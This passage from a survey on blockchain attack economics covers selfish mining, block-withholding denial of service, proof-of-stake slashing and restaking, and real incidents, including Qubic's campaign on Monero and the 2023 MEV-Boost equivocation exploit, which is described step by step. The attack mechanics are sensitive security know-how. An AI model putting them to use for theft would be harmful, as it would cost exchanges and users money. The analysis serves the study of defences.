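A miner could mine selfishly in one adjustment period and honestly in the next, when the difficulty is low. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2020), in *Profit lag and alternate network mining*, show that this can be profitable after two periods, but the miner then gives up the gain to lower the difficulty again. For the miner with 10% of the power and a γ of 0.9, the strategy is securely ahead only after about 13 adjustments, or more than six months. Whenever this strategy is better than honest mining, continuous selfish mining is even better.

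A miner can also leave Bitcoin for one difficulty adjustment period, mine a coin with the same hash function, and return once Bitcoin's difficulty has dropped. The miner withholds no blocks, and the strategy is profitable after the first return. Under Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's assumptions, a miner with 10% of the hash rate earns about 5% more this way.

They also claim that switching is always more profitable than selfish mining, but their proof leaves out a factor equal to the miner's share of the computing power. With that factor restored, switching raises the income of a miner with 40% of the power by 18%, while selfish mining raises it by 21% even when γ is 0. Switching is better for small miners, but the model assumes that the other coin stays as profitable as Bitcoin after the miner arrives. That assumption isn't plausible for a large Bitcoin miner moving to Bitcoin Cash, which has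 far less computing power and adjusts its difficulty after every block.

### The best withholding strategy

Some strategies are more profitable than Eyal and Sirer's. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) let the miner choose after every block whether to wait, publish enough blocks to tie, publish enough to win, or give up. They compute the best choice in each situation, assuming everyone else is honest.

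The main difference is that a miner following the best strategy doesn't always give up when it falls behind. With 35% of the power and γ = 0, a miner with one secret block against two public blocks should keep trying, and give up only when the public branch reaches three blocks. The gains are small. With exactly a third of the power, the miner gets 33.7% of the chain instead of 33.3%, and with 47.5% it gets 80.2% instead of 78.3%. The threshold at γ = 0 is therefore slightly below one third.

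The results are less favourable to Eyal and Sirer's remedy because the threshold is 23.2% instead of 25% when miners choose at random between equal branches. Under Bitcoin's normal rule, a selfish miner can win support in a tie only if it has a block ready when the honest block appears. Under random choice, it can catch up later and still attract half of the honest miners.

Sapirshtein and colleagues also prove that when messages take time to arrive, a miner of any size can gain from some deviation. Delays occasionally cause long accidental forks. A miner with many blocks on a branch that is one block behind would lose them all by switching, so it should keep mining on that branch and try to catch up. Honest mining is therefore not exactly the best response, but a small miner would hardly ever have many blocks on such a branch, so its average gain must be tiny.

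Any miner that profits from selfish mining can also attempt double spends at no cost, because it is already building secret branches and can put a conflicting payment in each one.

### When honest mining is an equilibrium

If no miner is above the threshold, honest mining by everyone is a Nash equilibrium. Kiayias and colleagues (2016), in *Blockchain Mining Games*, prove bounds on the threshold for two simplified games, again with the share of blocks as the payoff:

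- **Miners publish every block at once but choose which block to extend.** The threshold is between 36.1% and 45.5%, and experiments put it at about 42%. Above it, a miner can gain by ignoring the longest chain even without secrecy.
- **Miners can withhold a block but must announce that they have found it.** The threshold is at least 30.8%.

In *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026) allow more deviations, including splitting one miner's power between honest and strategic mining. They also let γ depend on which side caught up to create the tie. Their algorithm finds the threshold to within 0.1 percentage points for any pair of γ values, and they prove that increasing either value never raises the threshold.

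In most of these models, every block earns the same reward. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2025), in *Selfish Mining under General Stochastic Rewards*, let the rewards vary at random. The variation will matter more as transaction fees replace new coins, because a miner that finds a block with low fees risks little by keeping it secret.

Even below the threshold, honest mining is only one possible equilibrium. In the model by Biais and colleagues, miners may also leave the longest chain together, because coins earned on a branch that others have abandoned are worthless. A model that counts only a miner's share of the blocks omits this incentive to mine on the same branch as everyone else.

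### Making honest mining unprofitable

An attacker may want to stop the chain altogether, for example because it has bet against the coin. Mirkin, Klages-Mundt and colleagues (2019), in *BDoS*, describe how it could do this by giving other miners a reason to switch off their machines:

1. The attacker finds a block but publishes only its header, a short summary that proves the work without revealing the transactions. It then stops mining.
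2. If the others stop too, the chain halts, and the attack costs nothing more.
3. If another miner finds a competing block, the attacker publishes its full block and creates a tie. The other miner may then lose its reward.

Whether miners stop depends on the profitability factor, ω, which is the revenue from each dollar spent on mining when there is no attack. Mining is normally worthwhile if ω is above 1. While the attacker's header is public, a new block survives with probability (1 − γ)(1 − a), where a is the attacker's share of the mining power. This probability is about 40% if a is 21% and γ is one half. With ω at 1.47, a dollar spent on mining then returns 58 cents.

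A large miner has another reason to continue, which is that its next block would end the standstill and make mining profitable again. Mirkin and colleagues find that stopping is the best choice for a miner with a share b of the power, whatever the others do, if

ω < (a + b + ab) / (b + ab + (1 − γ)a(1 − a)).

If the attacker has 20% and γ is one half, a miner with 10% stops when ω is below 1.6, and one with 16% stops when it is below about 1.44. Appealing to the common good doesn't help, because if others keep mining, they will end the standstill anyway, which gives each miner even more reason to save its electricity.

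Mirkin and colleagues estimated that each dollar of electricity returned $1.47 in March 2020, and that an attacker with 21% of Bitcoin's computing power could have caused all rational miners to stop mining. The 21% figure is sensitive to this return. If miners break even overall and electricity is 60% of their costs, a dollar of electricity returns $1.67. To stop a miner with 16% of the power, the attacker would then need about 32%.

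Miners could try to avoid the attack by building on the published header, but the attacker can make their blocks worthless by never revealing the rest of its own. Mirkin and colleagues show that it is still an equilibrium for miners to stop mining. Miners could also favour other blocks over the attacker's in a tie. If this reduced γ to 0, an attacker with 20% of the mining power could make a miner with 10% stop only if ω were below about 1.14.

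The model's weakest assumption is that the coin keeps its value while the chain is at a standstill. Suppose a block pays $250,000 and takes about $150,000 of electricity to find on average. A miner with a 40% chance of collecting that reward would expect to lose about $50,000 by ending the standstill. But by Budish's estimate, a miner with 16% of Bitcoin's computing power owns machines worth about $2 billion. A long halt could make those machines worthless, so the miner would surely accept the $50,000 loss, even many times a day, to prevent one.

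This protection is much weaker on a smaller chain whose miners can use their machines to mine another coin. Mirkin and colleagues find that if two coins are about equally profitable to mine, even a small attacker can drive rational miners from one to the other.

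## Deciding whether confiscated stake deters an attack

A proof-of-stake chain holds its validators' deposits and can destroy them after an attack, whereas a proof-of-work chain cannot seize a miner's machines. Supporters of proof of stake therefore argue that an attack on a chain with a two-thirds quorum must cost at least a third of all the stake. This is true of only some attackers, because an attacker with enough votes can prevent the confiscation.

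If a chain has no penalties, a validator can sign a block on each of two branches without giving anything up, whereas a miner who works on both has to divide its computing power between them. A validator who hopes to double spend can therefore sign two conflicting blocks and wait to see whether others do the same. The attack succeeds if enough of them do, and the validator loses nothing if it fails. Researchers call this the nothing-at-stake problem.

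Slashing makes the attempt itself costly, because the two signatures publicly prove that whoever made them broke the rules. *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism* (Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón, 2018) gave an early version of the argument in Budish's terms, in which burning the stake adds a stock cost to the small flow cost of an attack. Ethereum's validators had about $33 billion at stake in June 2023, according to *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024). At an interest rate of 5% a year, tying up a third of that for a day costs about $1.5 million, while losing it costs $11 billion.

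### How signatures identify the guilty

A protocol has accountable safety if every safety violation leaves evidence that implicates at least a certain number of guilty validators and no honest ones. With a two-thirds quorum, that number is a third of the validators, because at least that many must have signed both conflicting blocks.

The contradiction is harder to spot when the votes come from different rounds. On Ethereum, each vote on finality names an earlier checkpoint as its source and a later one as its target. According to eth2book, a validator commits an offence if it casts two different votes for the same target, or if one of its votes spans another. For example, a validator that has voted from checkpoint 2 to 3 may not also vote from checkpoint 1 to 4. Proposing two different blocks for the same position in the chain is also an offence.

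### What Ethereum takes

Slashing starts when a proposer includes the evidence in a block. Ethereum then deducts an initial penalty, expels the validator and locks the rest of its stake for about 36 days. The initial penalty used to be 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ether for a standard validator. Since the 2025 Pectra upgrade, it has been only about 0.0078 ether, according to *Slashing on Ethereum*, a guide from Rated, a company that tracks validators. Pectra also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ether. Under the old rule, the initial penalty for a validator of that size would have been 64 ether. It is now half an ether, according to Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*.

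Most of the punishment for a real attack comes 18 days later. This correlation penalty depends on how much other stake Ethereum has slashed at around the same time:

penalty = min(B, 3XB/T).

B is the validator's own stake, X is all the stake slashed within 18 days before or after, and T is the total stake. A validator with 32 ether loses the following amounts:

| Share of all stake slashed | Correlation penalty |
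|---|---|
| This validator only | 0.0001 ether |
| 1% | 0.96 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| 25% | 24 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

eth2book estimates that the validator also loses up to 0.08 ether for the votes it misses while its stake is locked. A lone offender therefore loses about 0.09 ether in all, or 0.3% of its stake.

This is sensible treatment for an operator who has made a mistake, but it weakens the argument about free attempts. The first validator to sign two blocks and look for followers risks very little. In the earlier break-even formula, with r = 1, G = 10 and no cost, a penalty S of 32 meant that a node needed a 77% chance of success before it would join an attack. If S is 0.09, the node needs only a 10% chance. If validators with a tenth of the stake attack and fail, S is 9.6 and the required chance is 51%. Validators lose nearly all their stake in a failed attack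 only if the attack came close to having the third of the total stake it needed.

### Withdrawing before the evidence appears

Identifying guilty validators is no use if they have already withdrawn their stake. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (Tas, Tse and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a stronger property, slashable safety, under which everyone can identify the guilty validators while their stake is still locked. The paper proves that a live proof-of-stake protocol can't guarantee this for even one validator unless its users trust something outside the protocol.

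*Babylon* (2022) also gives this proof, which uses an attack on old history. Suppose a chain's founders serve as its first validators, hand over to a group called the Reds and withdraw their stake. They then use their old keys to sign a second history that branches off at an early block, and in it they hand over to a group called the Blues. The founders held all the votes at that block, so the second history has valid quorums.

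Carol now joins the network and sees both histories. The founders have signed both, but they have no stake left to lose. The Reds are honest, so a protocol with slashable safety would have to punish some of the Blues. But if the Blues were honest and the founders had invented the Reds, Carol would see the same messages. The protocol would then punish honest validators, which slashable safety forbids.

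Cryptography helps only partly. A protocol can tell validators to delete old keys, but attackers can keep theirs. It can also require slow computations that show how old a history is, but attackers can run them for two histories at once.

In practice, users get a recent checkpoint from people they trust and ignore any history that branches off before it. Agreeing on checkpoints takes time, so chains make validators wait before they can withdraw their stake. Tas and colleagues list delays of 13 days for Ethereum, 14 for Avalanche and 21 for Cosmos chains, as of 2022.

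Tas and colleagues propose using Bitcoin to establish which history came first. At regular intervals, validators record a hash of their latest final block and their signatures on Bitcoin. If two histories conflict, Carol follows the one recorded earlier. Validators can then withdraw their stake as soon as Bitcoin confirms their request, which took less than five hours in experiments. Tas and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin transactions cost under $10,000 a year.

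Attackers with more than two thirds of the votes can still record the hash of a block and keep the block secret. Because they might publish the block later, Carol's node has to stop when it sees such a hash, which protects safety but gives up liveness.

Slashing also can't take more than the stake is worth, which may not be much on a new chain. Users of such a chain can wait until a block's hash is on Bitcoin before they accept a payment. As long as Bitcoin is secure, this protects them no matter how many validators are malicious, but payments become as slow as Bitcoin's.

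### Punishing the attacker and nobody else

Budish and colleagues classify attacks by who loses money afterwards, not counting the proceeds of the theft. Suppose attackers hold $40 million of stake and honest validators hold $60 million:

| Type of attack | Attackers have left | Honest validators have left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $40 million | $60 million |
| Expensive because the coin collapses (here by half) | $20 million | $30 million |
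| Expensive without a collapse | $6.7 million | $60 million |

Slashing is meant to produce the outcome in the last row. The attackers keep $6.7 million because only a third of the total stake has to sign both blocks. A coalition with 60% of the stake would keep almost half of its money.

Budish and colleagues prove that such targeted punishment is impossible in two common settings. One is a protocol that keeps running no matter how many validators go offline, as longest-chain protocols do. Suppose the attackers hold half of the resources, cut themselves off and build their own chain as though everyone else were offline, while the honest half keeps building its chain. When the attackers publish theirs, newcomers see two groups that each seem to have continued while the other was absent. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed. The result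 applies to proof-of-stake chains that use the longest-chain rule as well as to Bitcoin.

Confiscation can also fail to deter an attack when there is no limit on how late messages can arrive. Suppose attackers with a third of the stake talk to two honest groups that can't hear each other, and pretend to each that they have heard nothing from the other. To stay live, both groups have to confirm blocks, and these will conflict. If the connection stays down for long enough, the attackers can withdraw and sell their coins before anyone notices, so a later collapse in the price wouldn't hurt them either.

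Budish and colleagues then construct a protocol that does punish only the attackers, under four conditions:

- Honest validators stay online.
- Every message arrives within a known time, which may be days.
- Stake stays locked for longer than that time.
- The attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake.

The protocol adds a third round of voting because with the usual two, the evidence might not reach everyone in time. Once honest validators have the evidence, they agree on a new starting block that leaves out the confiscated stake. They can do this because they are now in the majority. Attackers who started with 60% of the stake and lost a third of the total would have 27 of the remaining 67 points, or 40%. That would be enough to halt an ordinary voting protocol, so the recovery uses a slower procedure that needs only an honest majority.

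Attackers with two thirds of the stake can form a quorum by themselves and withdraw their stake before any block contains the penalty. A higher quorum would raise the share needed to escape the penalty. If blocks needed 90% of the votes, the protocol could punish any coalition below 90%, but anyone with slightly more than 10% could halt the chain.

Halting Ethereum is cheap because the protocol takes stake from silent validators only gradually, since silence doesn't prove that a validator is attacking. Budish calculates that halting the chain for a day would cost an attacker 0.09% of the honest stake, and halting it for a week would cost 4.7%. With a 90% quorum, a week would cost only about 1%.

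Ethereum resembles the protocol in this proof. It has slashing, a two-thirds quorum and a long wait for withdrawals, and its penalties for inactivity encourage validators to stay online. But it doesn't use the third round of voting that the proof relies on. The theorem therefore supports the main choices in Ethereum's design but doesn't prove that Ethereum can always punish an attacker with less than two thirds of the stake.

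### How much an attacker could steal

Even if an attacker is sure to lose their stake, the loss deters an attack only if it exceeds the gain. In June 2023, Ethereum carried about $410 billion in assets, 37 times the $11 billion that an attacker would have lost. Deb and colleagues argue that $410 billion is the wrong figure to compare with the loss, and reduce it in several steps.

Attackers can't take other people's coins and can only reverse recent payments, as under proof of work. If a conflicting history appears days after the original, everyone who was online knows which came first. Deb and colleagues call the time when people might still be confused the "reversion period".

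Most reversals within that period yield nothing either. If Alice swaps one token for another on the blockchain, reversing the block undoes both sides of the trade. But if she sells ether to an exchange for dollars and the block is reversed, the exchange loses the ether and can't get the dollars back. The same problem affects bridges, which release coins on one blockchain in return for coins on another.

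An exchange can protect itself by paying out only after the reversion period ends. A bridge has to wait longer, because attackers may be able to delay the evidence on the receiving chain.

Suppose users move $20 billion during one reversion period. Of this, $3 billion goes through exchanges and bridges, which pay out $1 billion of it without waiting. The attackers can then steal at most $1 billion, so losing $11 billion would deter them.

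The main gap in this calculation is the money an attacker could make by betting against the coin. Deb and colleagues include such bets when they define the profit from an attack, but their limits count only reversed payments. According to Budish, ether futures on the main cryptocurrency exchanges came to about $9.5 billion in April 2024. Even an attacker who held every short position in that market would have gained less than $11 billion if ether had become worthless. Confiscation could stop deterring attacks if the market for such bets grew faster than the stake.

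### Paying the victims from the attackers' stake

Ethereum destroys confiscated stake, so an exchange that lost money in an attack gets none of it. Deb and colleagues propose using most of this stake as insurance. An exchange that wants to pay customers immediately would buy cover at an auction, and the validators would receive the premium. If validators then signed conflicting blocks, their stake would compensate the exchange.

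The exchange has to buy its insurance two reversion periods in advance. Otherwise, the attackers could reverse the insurance purchase along with the payment it covers.

The total cover on sale is limited to what an attack is sure to forfeit. Suppose the total stake is $33 billion and an attack would forfeit at least $11 billion of it. If the protocol reserved 80% of each deposit for insurance, it could offer $8.8 billion of cover and would burn the other $2.2 billion after an attack. If nothing were burned, attackers could buy all the insurance themselves and recover their entire forfeited stake as compensation. The burned amount also has to exceed what they could steal from people who didn't buy cover.

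Nobody knows how much money exchanges and bridges pay out early. An advantage of the scheme is that they would reveal the amount by buying cover. If they wanted more cover than was available, premiums would rise and attract more stake.

Honest users could still lose money under this scheme, although Deb and colleagues say they never would. The insurance pays in the chain's own coin, so an exchange that lost $1 billion in cash would recover only half of it if the attack halved the coin's price. The insurance also pays nothing unless the slashing takes place, and attackers with two thirds of the votes can prevent that.

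### One deposit for several services

Some validators use the same deposit to secure several services, an arrangement called restaking. They can lose the deposit only once, but they may be able to attack all the services together. The best-known restaking system is EigenLayer, whose developer employs Deb and colleagues. *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (2025) compares restaking with rehypothecation, in which a financial firm reuses its clients' collateral to secure its own borrowing.

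Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, call a network secure if no group of validators can gain more than its total stake by attacking a set of services. In one of their examples, the network is not secure because three validators with a combined stake of 3 can gain a total of 4 by attacking four services.

A secure network can also become profitable to attack if a validator loses its stake for an unrelated reason. Suppose three validators each have a stake of 1, and each pair of them secures one service. Attacking a service yields 1 and requires all of its validators. Attacking one service would gain 1 and lose 2, and attacking all three would gain 3 and lose 3, so no attack makes a profit. If a software error wipes out one validator's stake, the other two can attack all three services by themselves, gaining 3 and losing 2.

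Spare stake limits this danger. Suppose the stake of every group that could carry out an attack exceeds the gain by at least a fraction b. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that if a fraction x of all the stake suddenly disappears, the total loss, including any attacks that follow, is at most

(1 + 1/b)x.

With a margin of 10%, losing 0.1% of the stake can't lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%. The three validators in the example would need a stake of 1.5 each, which is a margin of 50%, for the two survivors to have no reason to attack.

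The margin is hard to verify because checking whether a large network is secure is computationally intractable in general, though Durvasula and Roughgarden give simpler tests that are sufficient to show security. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) points out that the margin a service needs may also depend on any number of other services. For a service that doesn't want to depend on services it hasn't chosen, Durvasula and Roughgarden offer a version that counts only the validators who work exclusively for that service or its chosen partners. This gives up much of the saving that made restaking attractive.

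*Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) studies a compromise in which a validator promises only part of its stake to each service, so one failure doesn't necessarily use up the entire deposit. The parts may add up to more than the whole stake.

### When the attackers control the punishment

A slashing penalty is a transaction, so it takes effect only when validators finalise a block that contains it. *Too Late to Slash*, by Chung and Liu-Zhang (September 2026), examines what happens when the validators who would have to approve the penalty are the ones it would punish.

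The analysis depends on the monopoly threshold, the smallest voting weight with which any coalition can both finalise two conflicting blocks and keep chosen transactions off the chain. In a committee of 100 with a quorum of 67, the threshold is 67 votes. A coalition of 34 could fork the chain if a network partition split the honest validators, and could block penalties by halting the chain, but it could not then withdraw its own stake. A coalition of 67 can keep the chain running, leave out the evidence against its members and approve their withdrawals.

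Each rational validator's payoff is

u = ε if the attack succeeds, minus s if the validator is slashed or its stake is trapped.

Here ε is the validator's gain and s is its stake. Validators don't know which of the others are honest. If they had to find out by signing conflicting blocks, slashing would deter them. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's game, validators first state publicly whether they are willing to attack, which carries no penalty because it isn't a conflicting vote. If the willing validators reach the threshold, they attack together; otherwise they all go on validating honestly.

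| Validator's choice | Too few are willing | Enough are willing |
|---|---|---|
| State willingness and follow the plan | 0 | ε |
| Stay honest | 0 | 0 |

Following the plan is a Nash equilibrium however many validators are honest, because no validator can earn more than 0 below the threshold or more than ε above it. The size of the stake doesn't matter, so a validator with 32 ether at stake would join for a gain of 0.01 ether. This is because no validator does anything punishable until the coalition is strong enough to block the punishment.

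This attack needs no outside funding. The magnate who funds a contract on another blockchain comes from a separate 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Budish and colleagues. They show that a protocol can punish attackers who hold less than two thirds of the stake, and Chung and Liu-Zhang show why larger coalitions might form.

A protocol could pay validators to betray the coalition, as Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli propose. Chung and Liu-Zhang reply that each member could lock up a separate deposit when it joins, and that all members would lose their deposits if the protocol slashed any member. Their proof requires each deposit to cover all the rewards its owner could earn by reporting the others. In a committee of 100 validators with 32 ether each, if reporters received everything the protocol confiscated, each deposit would have to be 99 times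 the validator's stake.

Ethereum's rewards are much smaller, at about 0.0078 ether per offender, but it has more than a million validators, so the required deposit would be about 8,350 ether each. A million separate validators could not afford this, though a few large operators could. A smaller deposit might be enough, since the proof doesn't show that the full amount is necessary. Still, generous rewards for betrayal seem a better defence than the theorem suggests.

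Another response would be to punish validators for stating their intent. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that this fails if validators can do so anonymously, because the protocol couldn't tell whom to punish and would risk confiscating honest validators' stake.

### How much depends on the assumptions

As in the bribery game with a contract, honest play by everyone is also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a validator loses nothing by being the only one to state its willingness to take part. This result and the claim that any positive gain ε is enough both depend on the model's assumption that taking part costs nothing. If taking part instead costs 1 in fees, effort and legal risk, and ε is 10, a validator should join only if it thinks the attack has more than a 10% chance of going ahead. If ε is below 1, it should never join.

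The model also leaves out any fall in the coin's price. As before, this omission doesn't matter for a small validator whose vote the coalition can spare, but it does for a large operator. If one operator runs 34 of the 100 validators, the others can't reach the threshold with their 66 votes. With 32 ether per validator, a 20% fall in the price would cost this operator the equivalent of about 218 ether, so it should refuse unless its share of the proceeds is larger than that. Concentrated stake, usually considered a weakness, would help deter the attack in this case.

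The attackers also have to withdraw their stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang assume that withdrawals complete on both branches before the game ends, and count the stake as lost if they don't. On a chain that makes validators wait two or three weeks to withdraw, the coalition would have to stay together and suppress the evidence throughout the wait, while anyone could see two conflicting final histories signed by the same validators.

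### Enforcement from outside the chain

Users who see this can agree to run software that follows a history in which the attackers lose their stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang call this social slashing and accept that it may be the only remedy after such an attack. According to Budish, Ethereum's documentation similarly describes the defences against an attacker with two thirds of the stake as the cost of acquiring that much ether and "the option to fall back to the social layer".

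The threat doesn't have to be certain to work. If users would confiscate the stake with probability p, joining the attack pays only when

ε > ps.

A validator with 32 ether at stake and a gain of 1 ether should stay honest if p, the probability that users carry out social slashing, is above about 3%. If the gain is 16 ether, p must be above 50%. Social slashing can therefore deter thefts that are small compared with the stake even if users are unlikely to carry it out, but it can't deter very large ones.

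The hard part for users is choosing which branch to keep. People who were online can usually tell which appeared first, and could tell newcomers such as Carol. But if both appeared at about the same time, an exchange that had paid out on one branch would want to keep that branch, while people who had received money on the other would object. Deciding whom to punish should be easier, because the conflicting signatures identify the same validators whichever branch survives.

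Tas and colleagues object that nobody can say how secure such an agreement is. An attacker can target the trusted people if users rely on only a few, but agreement takes a long time if users rely on many. A small chain may not have an established community.

A separate blockchain could enforce the penalty instead. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) describes how, when stake is held on the chain it secures, an attacker can borrow the coins, attack, withdraw them and repay the loan. It proposes that validators of a smaller chain lock up bitcoins on Bitcoin, so that they can't block the penalty by controlling the smaller chain. If that chain forks, at least a third of its validators lose their bitcoins. The locked bitcoins would also keep their value if the smaller chain's coin collapsed. The design assumes that Bitcoin is secure. It also assumes that at least one member of a special committee is honest,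 because Bitcoin can't yet enforce the penalty's conditions by itself.

Courts can go further than any of these, because they can seize an attacker's other property and impose prison sentences. Budish agrees that this would work but objects, as he does to rescues of Bitcoin, that a blockchain was supposed to do without such help. Courts also need to know whom to charge. That is probably easiest on a large chain such as Ethereum, where a coalition with two thirds of the stake would almost have to include well-known companies. On a small chain, a few anonymous people might hold enough stake to attack.

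## Comparing the models with attacks that happened

We can test a condition for when an attack pays by filling in the gain, cost and penalty from a real case and asking who bore the loss. The double spends on small coins between 2018 and 2020 fit the models well. In several later cases, the attack's funding or gain came from sources outside the games described so far.

### Double spends on small coins

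Thieves double-spent Bitcoin Gold in 2018 and 2020, and Ethereum Classic in 2019 and 2020. The largest thefts came to millions of dollars. In August 2020, one attack on Ethereum Classic replaced several thousand blocks. Blocks on that chain arrive about every 13 seconds, so 3,000 of them take only about 11 hours. An exchange that counts blocks without considering how much work they represent can easily pay out too soon.

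Budish's condition predicts attacks on chains like these, which pay miners little and use hash functions for which attackers can rent computing power. Suppose a block pays $20. Honest miners then spend about $60,000 on 3,000 blocks, and an attacker with the same costs would spend slightly more to replace them. If rented power costs 50% more than honest mining and the coin's price falls by 10%, the attacker's net cost is about $36,000 after collecting the block rewards. The stolen coins also lose 10% of their value, so the attack makes a profit if they were worth more than $40,000 before the fall.

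The same calculation also shows a profit on days when nobody attacks, so the condition explains why these coins were vulnerable but not why thieves struck only a few times in three years. A thief also needed an exchange that would accept a large deposit of an obscure coin and quickly pay out something else in return, which was probably harder than renting the computing power.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

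In August 2025, Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks, had them mine Monero, a privacy-focused currency. Qubic announced a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining.

Monero's blocks don't reveal who mined them, so *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* identifies Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, traffic that Monero users had collected on Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic published after each week. Qubic mined 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks found between August and mid-October, or 23.4%. Its share was above 50% in a few single hours, but never over a whole day or week.

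The researchers also found ten periods, 430 hours in all, with unusually many abandoned blocks. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes late, so honest miners almost never built on them in a tie (γ was close to 0). Selfish mining should therefore have been profitable only with more than a third of the computing power. The next table applies Eyal and Sirer's formula to some of these periods.

| Period | Qubic's share of computing power | Predicted share of the chain | Actual share of the chain |
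|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| Second | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Third | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Eighth, the longest | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| All ten | 28.3% | 24.6% | 25.8% |

The formula correctly predicts whether Qubic gained or lost in every period except the second. The short periods are weak evidence, because the first contains only about 500 blocks and a difference of two points could be chance. Six times within about 95 minutes of the second period, Qubic mined two blocks on top of the same predecessor, so its own blocks competed with each other. It also lost all 14 of the ties that the researchers could identify. They suspect the pool was failing to coordinate its miners. No selfish-mining model in this literature includes an attacker who makes mistakes, and in this period Qubic lost more through its mistakes than the strategy could have gained.

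Unlike Bitcoin, Monero recalculates its difficulty continuously from recent blocks, so a selfish miner doesn't have to wait weeks for mining to get easier. The researchers estimate that the lower difficulty after each period gave Qubic about 462 extra blocks. But over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

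This was a small loss in money. Monero pays 0.6 coins per block, so 460 blocks were worth about $81,000 at the 17 October price of $293 per coin. Other miners also lost the work behind about 1,780 blocks that dropped out of the chain, 3.9% of all the blocks they found. The lower difficulty made up for some of that loss.

Outside money changes the payoffs. Qubic reported selling the coins it mined and using the proceeds to buy back and destroy its own QUBIC tokens and to pay bonuses to its miners. A bonus of more than about 4% of mining income was enough to cover the shortfall. This was a guided bribe, since miners earned it by lending Qubic their computers, whatever happened to Monero. A subsidised pool can mine selfishly at any size, so the one-third threshold applies only to pools that need the strategy to pay for itself.

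It is hard to say what Qubic gained from the money it spent. From 1 August to 17 October, the price of QUBIC fell by 43% and that of Monero by 1%, so a short seller of Monero would have gained almost nothing. The publicity may have had some value, but it can't be estimated from these prices.

Some Monero users also joined Qubic's network, reconstructed its hidden blocks and tried to publish them early, a response that the standard models leave out. They could do this because a pool has to tell its members which block to mine on, so it can't hide its secret branch from them. Qubic encrypted its messages, the users recovered the key, and Qubic changed its encryption several times. It finally withheld the transactions from its own miners until it was ready to publish a block. The researchers can't tell whether the early publication reduced Qubic's income, but keeping the branch secret clearly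 took effort, and Eyal and Sirer's model assumes it takes none.

### A proposer who took $20 million for a penalty of 1 ether

Trading bots on Ethereum make money from "sandwich" trades. A bot sees somebody is about to buy a token, buys it first, waits for that person's purchase to push up the price, and sells immediately. The bot needs all three trades to happen in that order, and the validator proposing the block could change the order or copy the bot's trades.

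Most validators therefore use MEV-Boost, in which specialised builders assemble blocks and a trusted intermediary, the relay, shows the proposer only a block's header. The relay reveals the trades after the proposer has signed the header. A proposer who then signs a different block has equivocated and loses stake, so slashing helps protect the bots' money.

Flashbots' *Post mortem*, by the organisation that maintains the relay software, describes how one proposer got around this in April 2023:

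1. The proposer registered a validator in March and waited for its turn to propose a block.
2. It offered trades on terms so bad that several bots committed large sums to sandwiching them.
3. A builder put the bots' trades into a block and sent it to a relay.
4. The proposer signed a header with false contents. The relay tried to publish the block, and other nodes rejected it as invalid.
5. The relay revealed the trades to the proposer anyway. The proposer built a new block that broke up the sandwiches and took the bots' money.

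Normally the relay's block would have had a head start, but step 4 meant that no valid version of it existed, so the new block was certain to win.

Flashbots puts the gain at about $20 million, and the U.S. Department of Justice puts it at about $25 million in *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. The penalty was at most 1 ether, plus up to 0.08 ether for missed votes. That is at most about $1,900 at the mid-November 2026 price of about $1,780 per ether. An attacker who loses $1,900 whether or not the attack succeeds, and gains $20 million if it does, should try even if the chance of success is one in 10,000. Confiscating the validator's entire deposit of 32 ether, worth about $57,000 at that price, would not have deterred this attack either.

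None of the voting games above would have predicted this attack, because the proposer needed no coalition, outvoted nobody and reversed no confirmed payment. The proposer profited from a market in the order of trades by exploiting a fault in software outside the consensus protocol. Once somebody had found the fault, the simplest condition was enough to work out whether the attack would pay. Sigma Prime, which develops Ethereum software, points out that equivocating is rational only if the profit exceeds the penalty.

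The fix made the attack less likely to succeed but didn't change the penalty. Relays now have to publish a block successfully before revealing its contents. According to *Equivocation attacks in mev-boost and ePBS* (D'Amato and Neuder, 2023), this stopped the original attack but left a harder one. A proposer could still read the block once it reached the network, build a competing block and try to win a majority of the votes for that slot. A proposer with two slots in a row would need only about 30% of the votes.

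Flashbots describes a second weakness. A proposer could request the block too late for it to make its slot and still learn the contents. Relays responded by refusing requests made more than two seconds into a slot, but some honest validators with slow connections then missed their slots, so the relays raised the limit to three seconds. Relays cannot tell a late honest proposer from a dishonest one, so any limit strict enough to stop every attacker would also exclude honest nodes.

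### What the court decided

Prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and conspiracy in May 2024. They argued that the brothers had deceived the bots by posing as "an honest validator", according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. The defence called the brothers' actions a legitimate trading strategy. The trial ended without a verdict in November 2025 because the jury couldn't agree.

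On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she found no material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires. She also described Ethereum as an adversarial environment without terms of use. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral".

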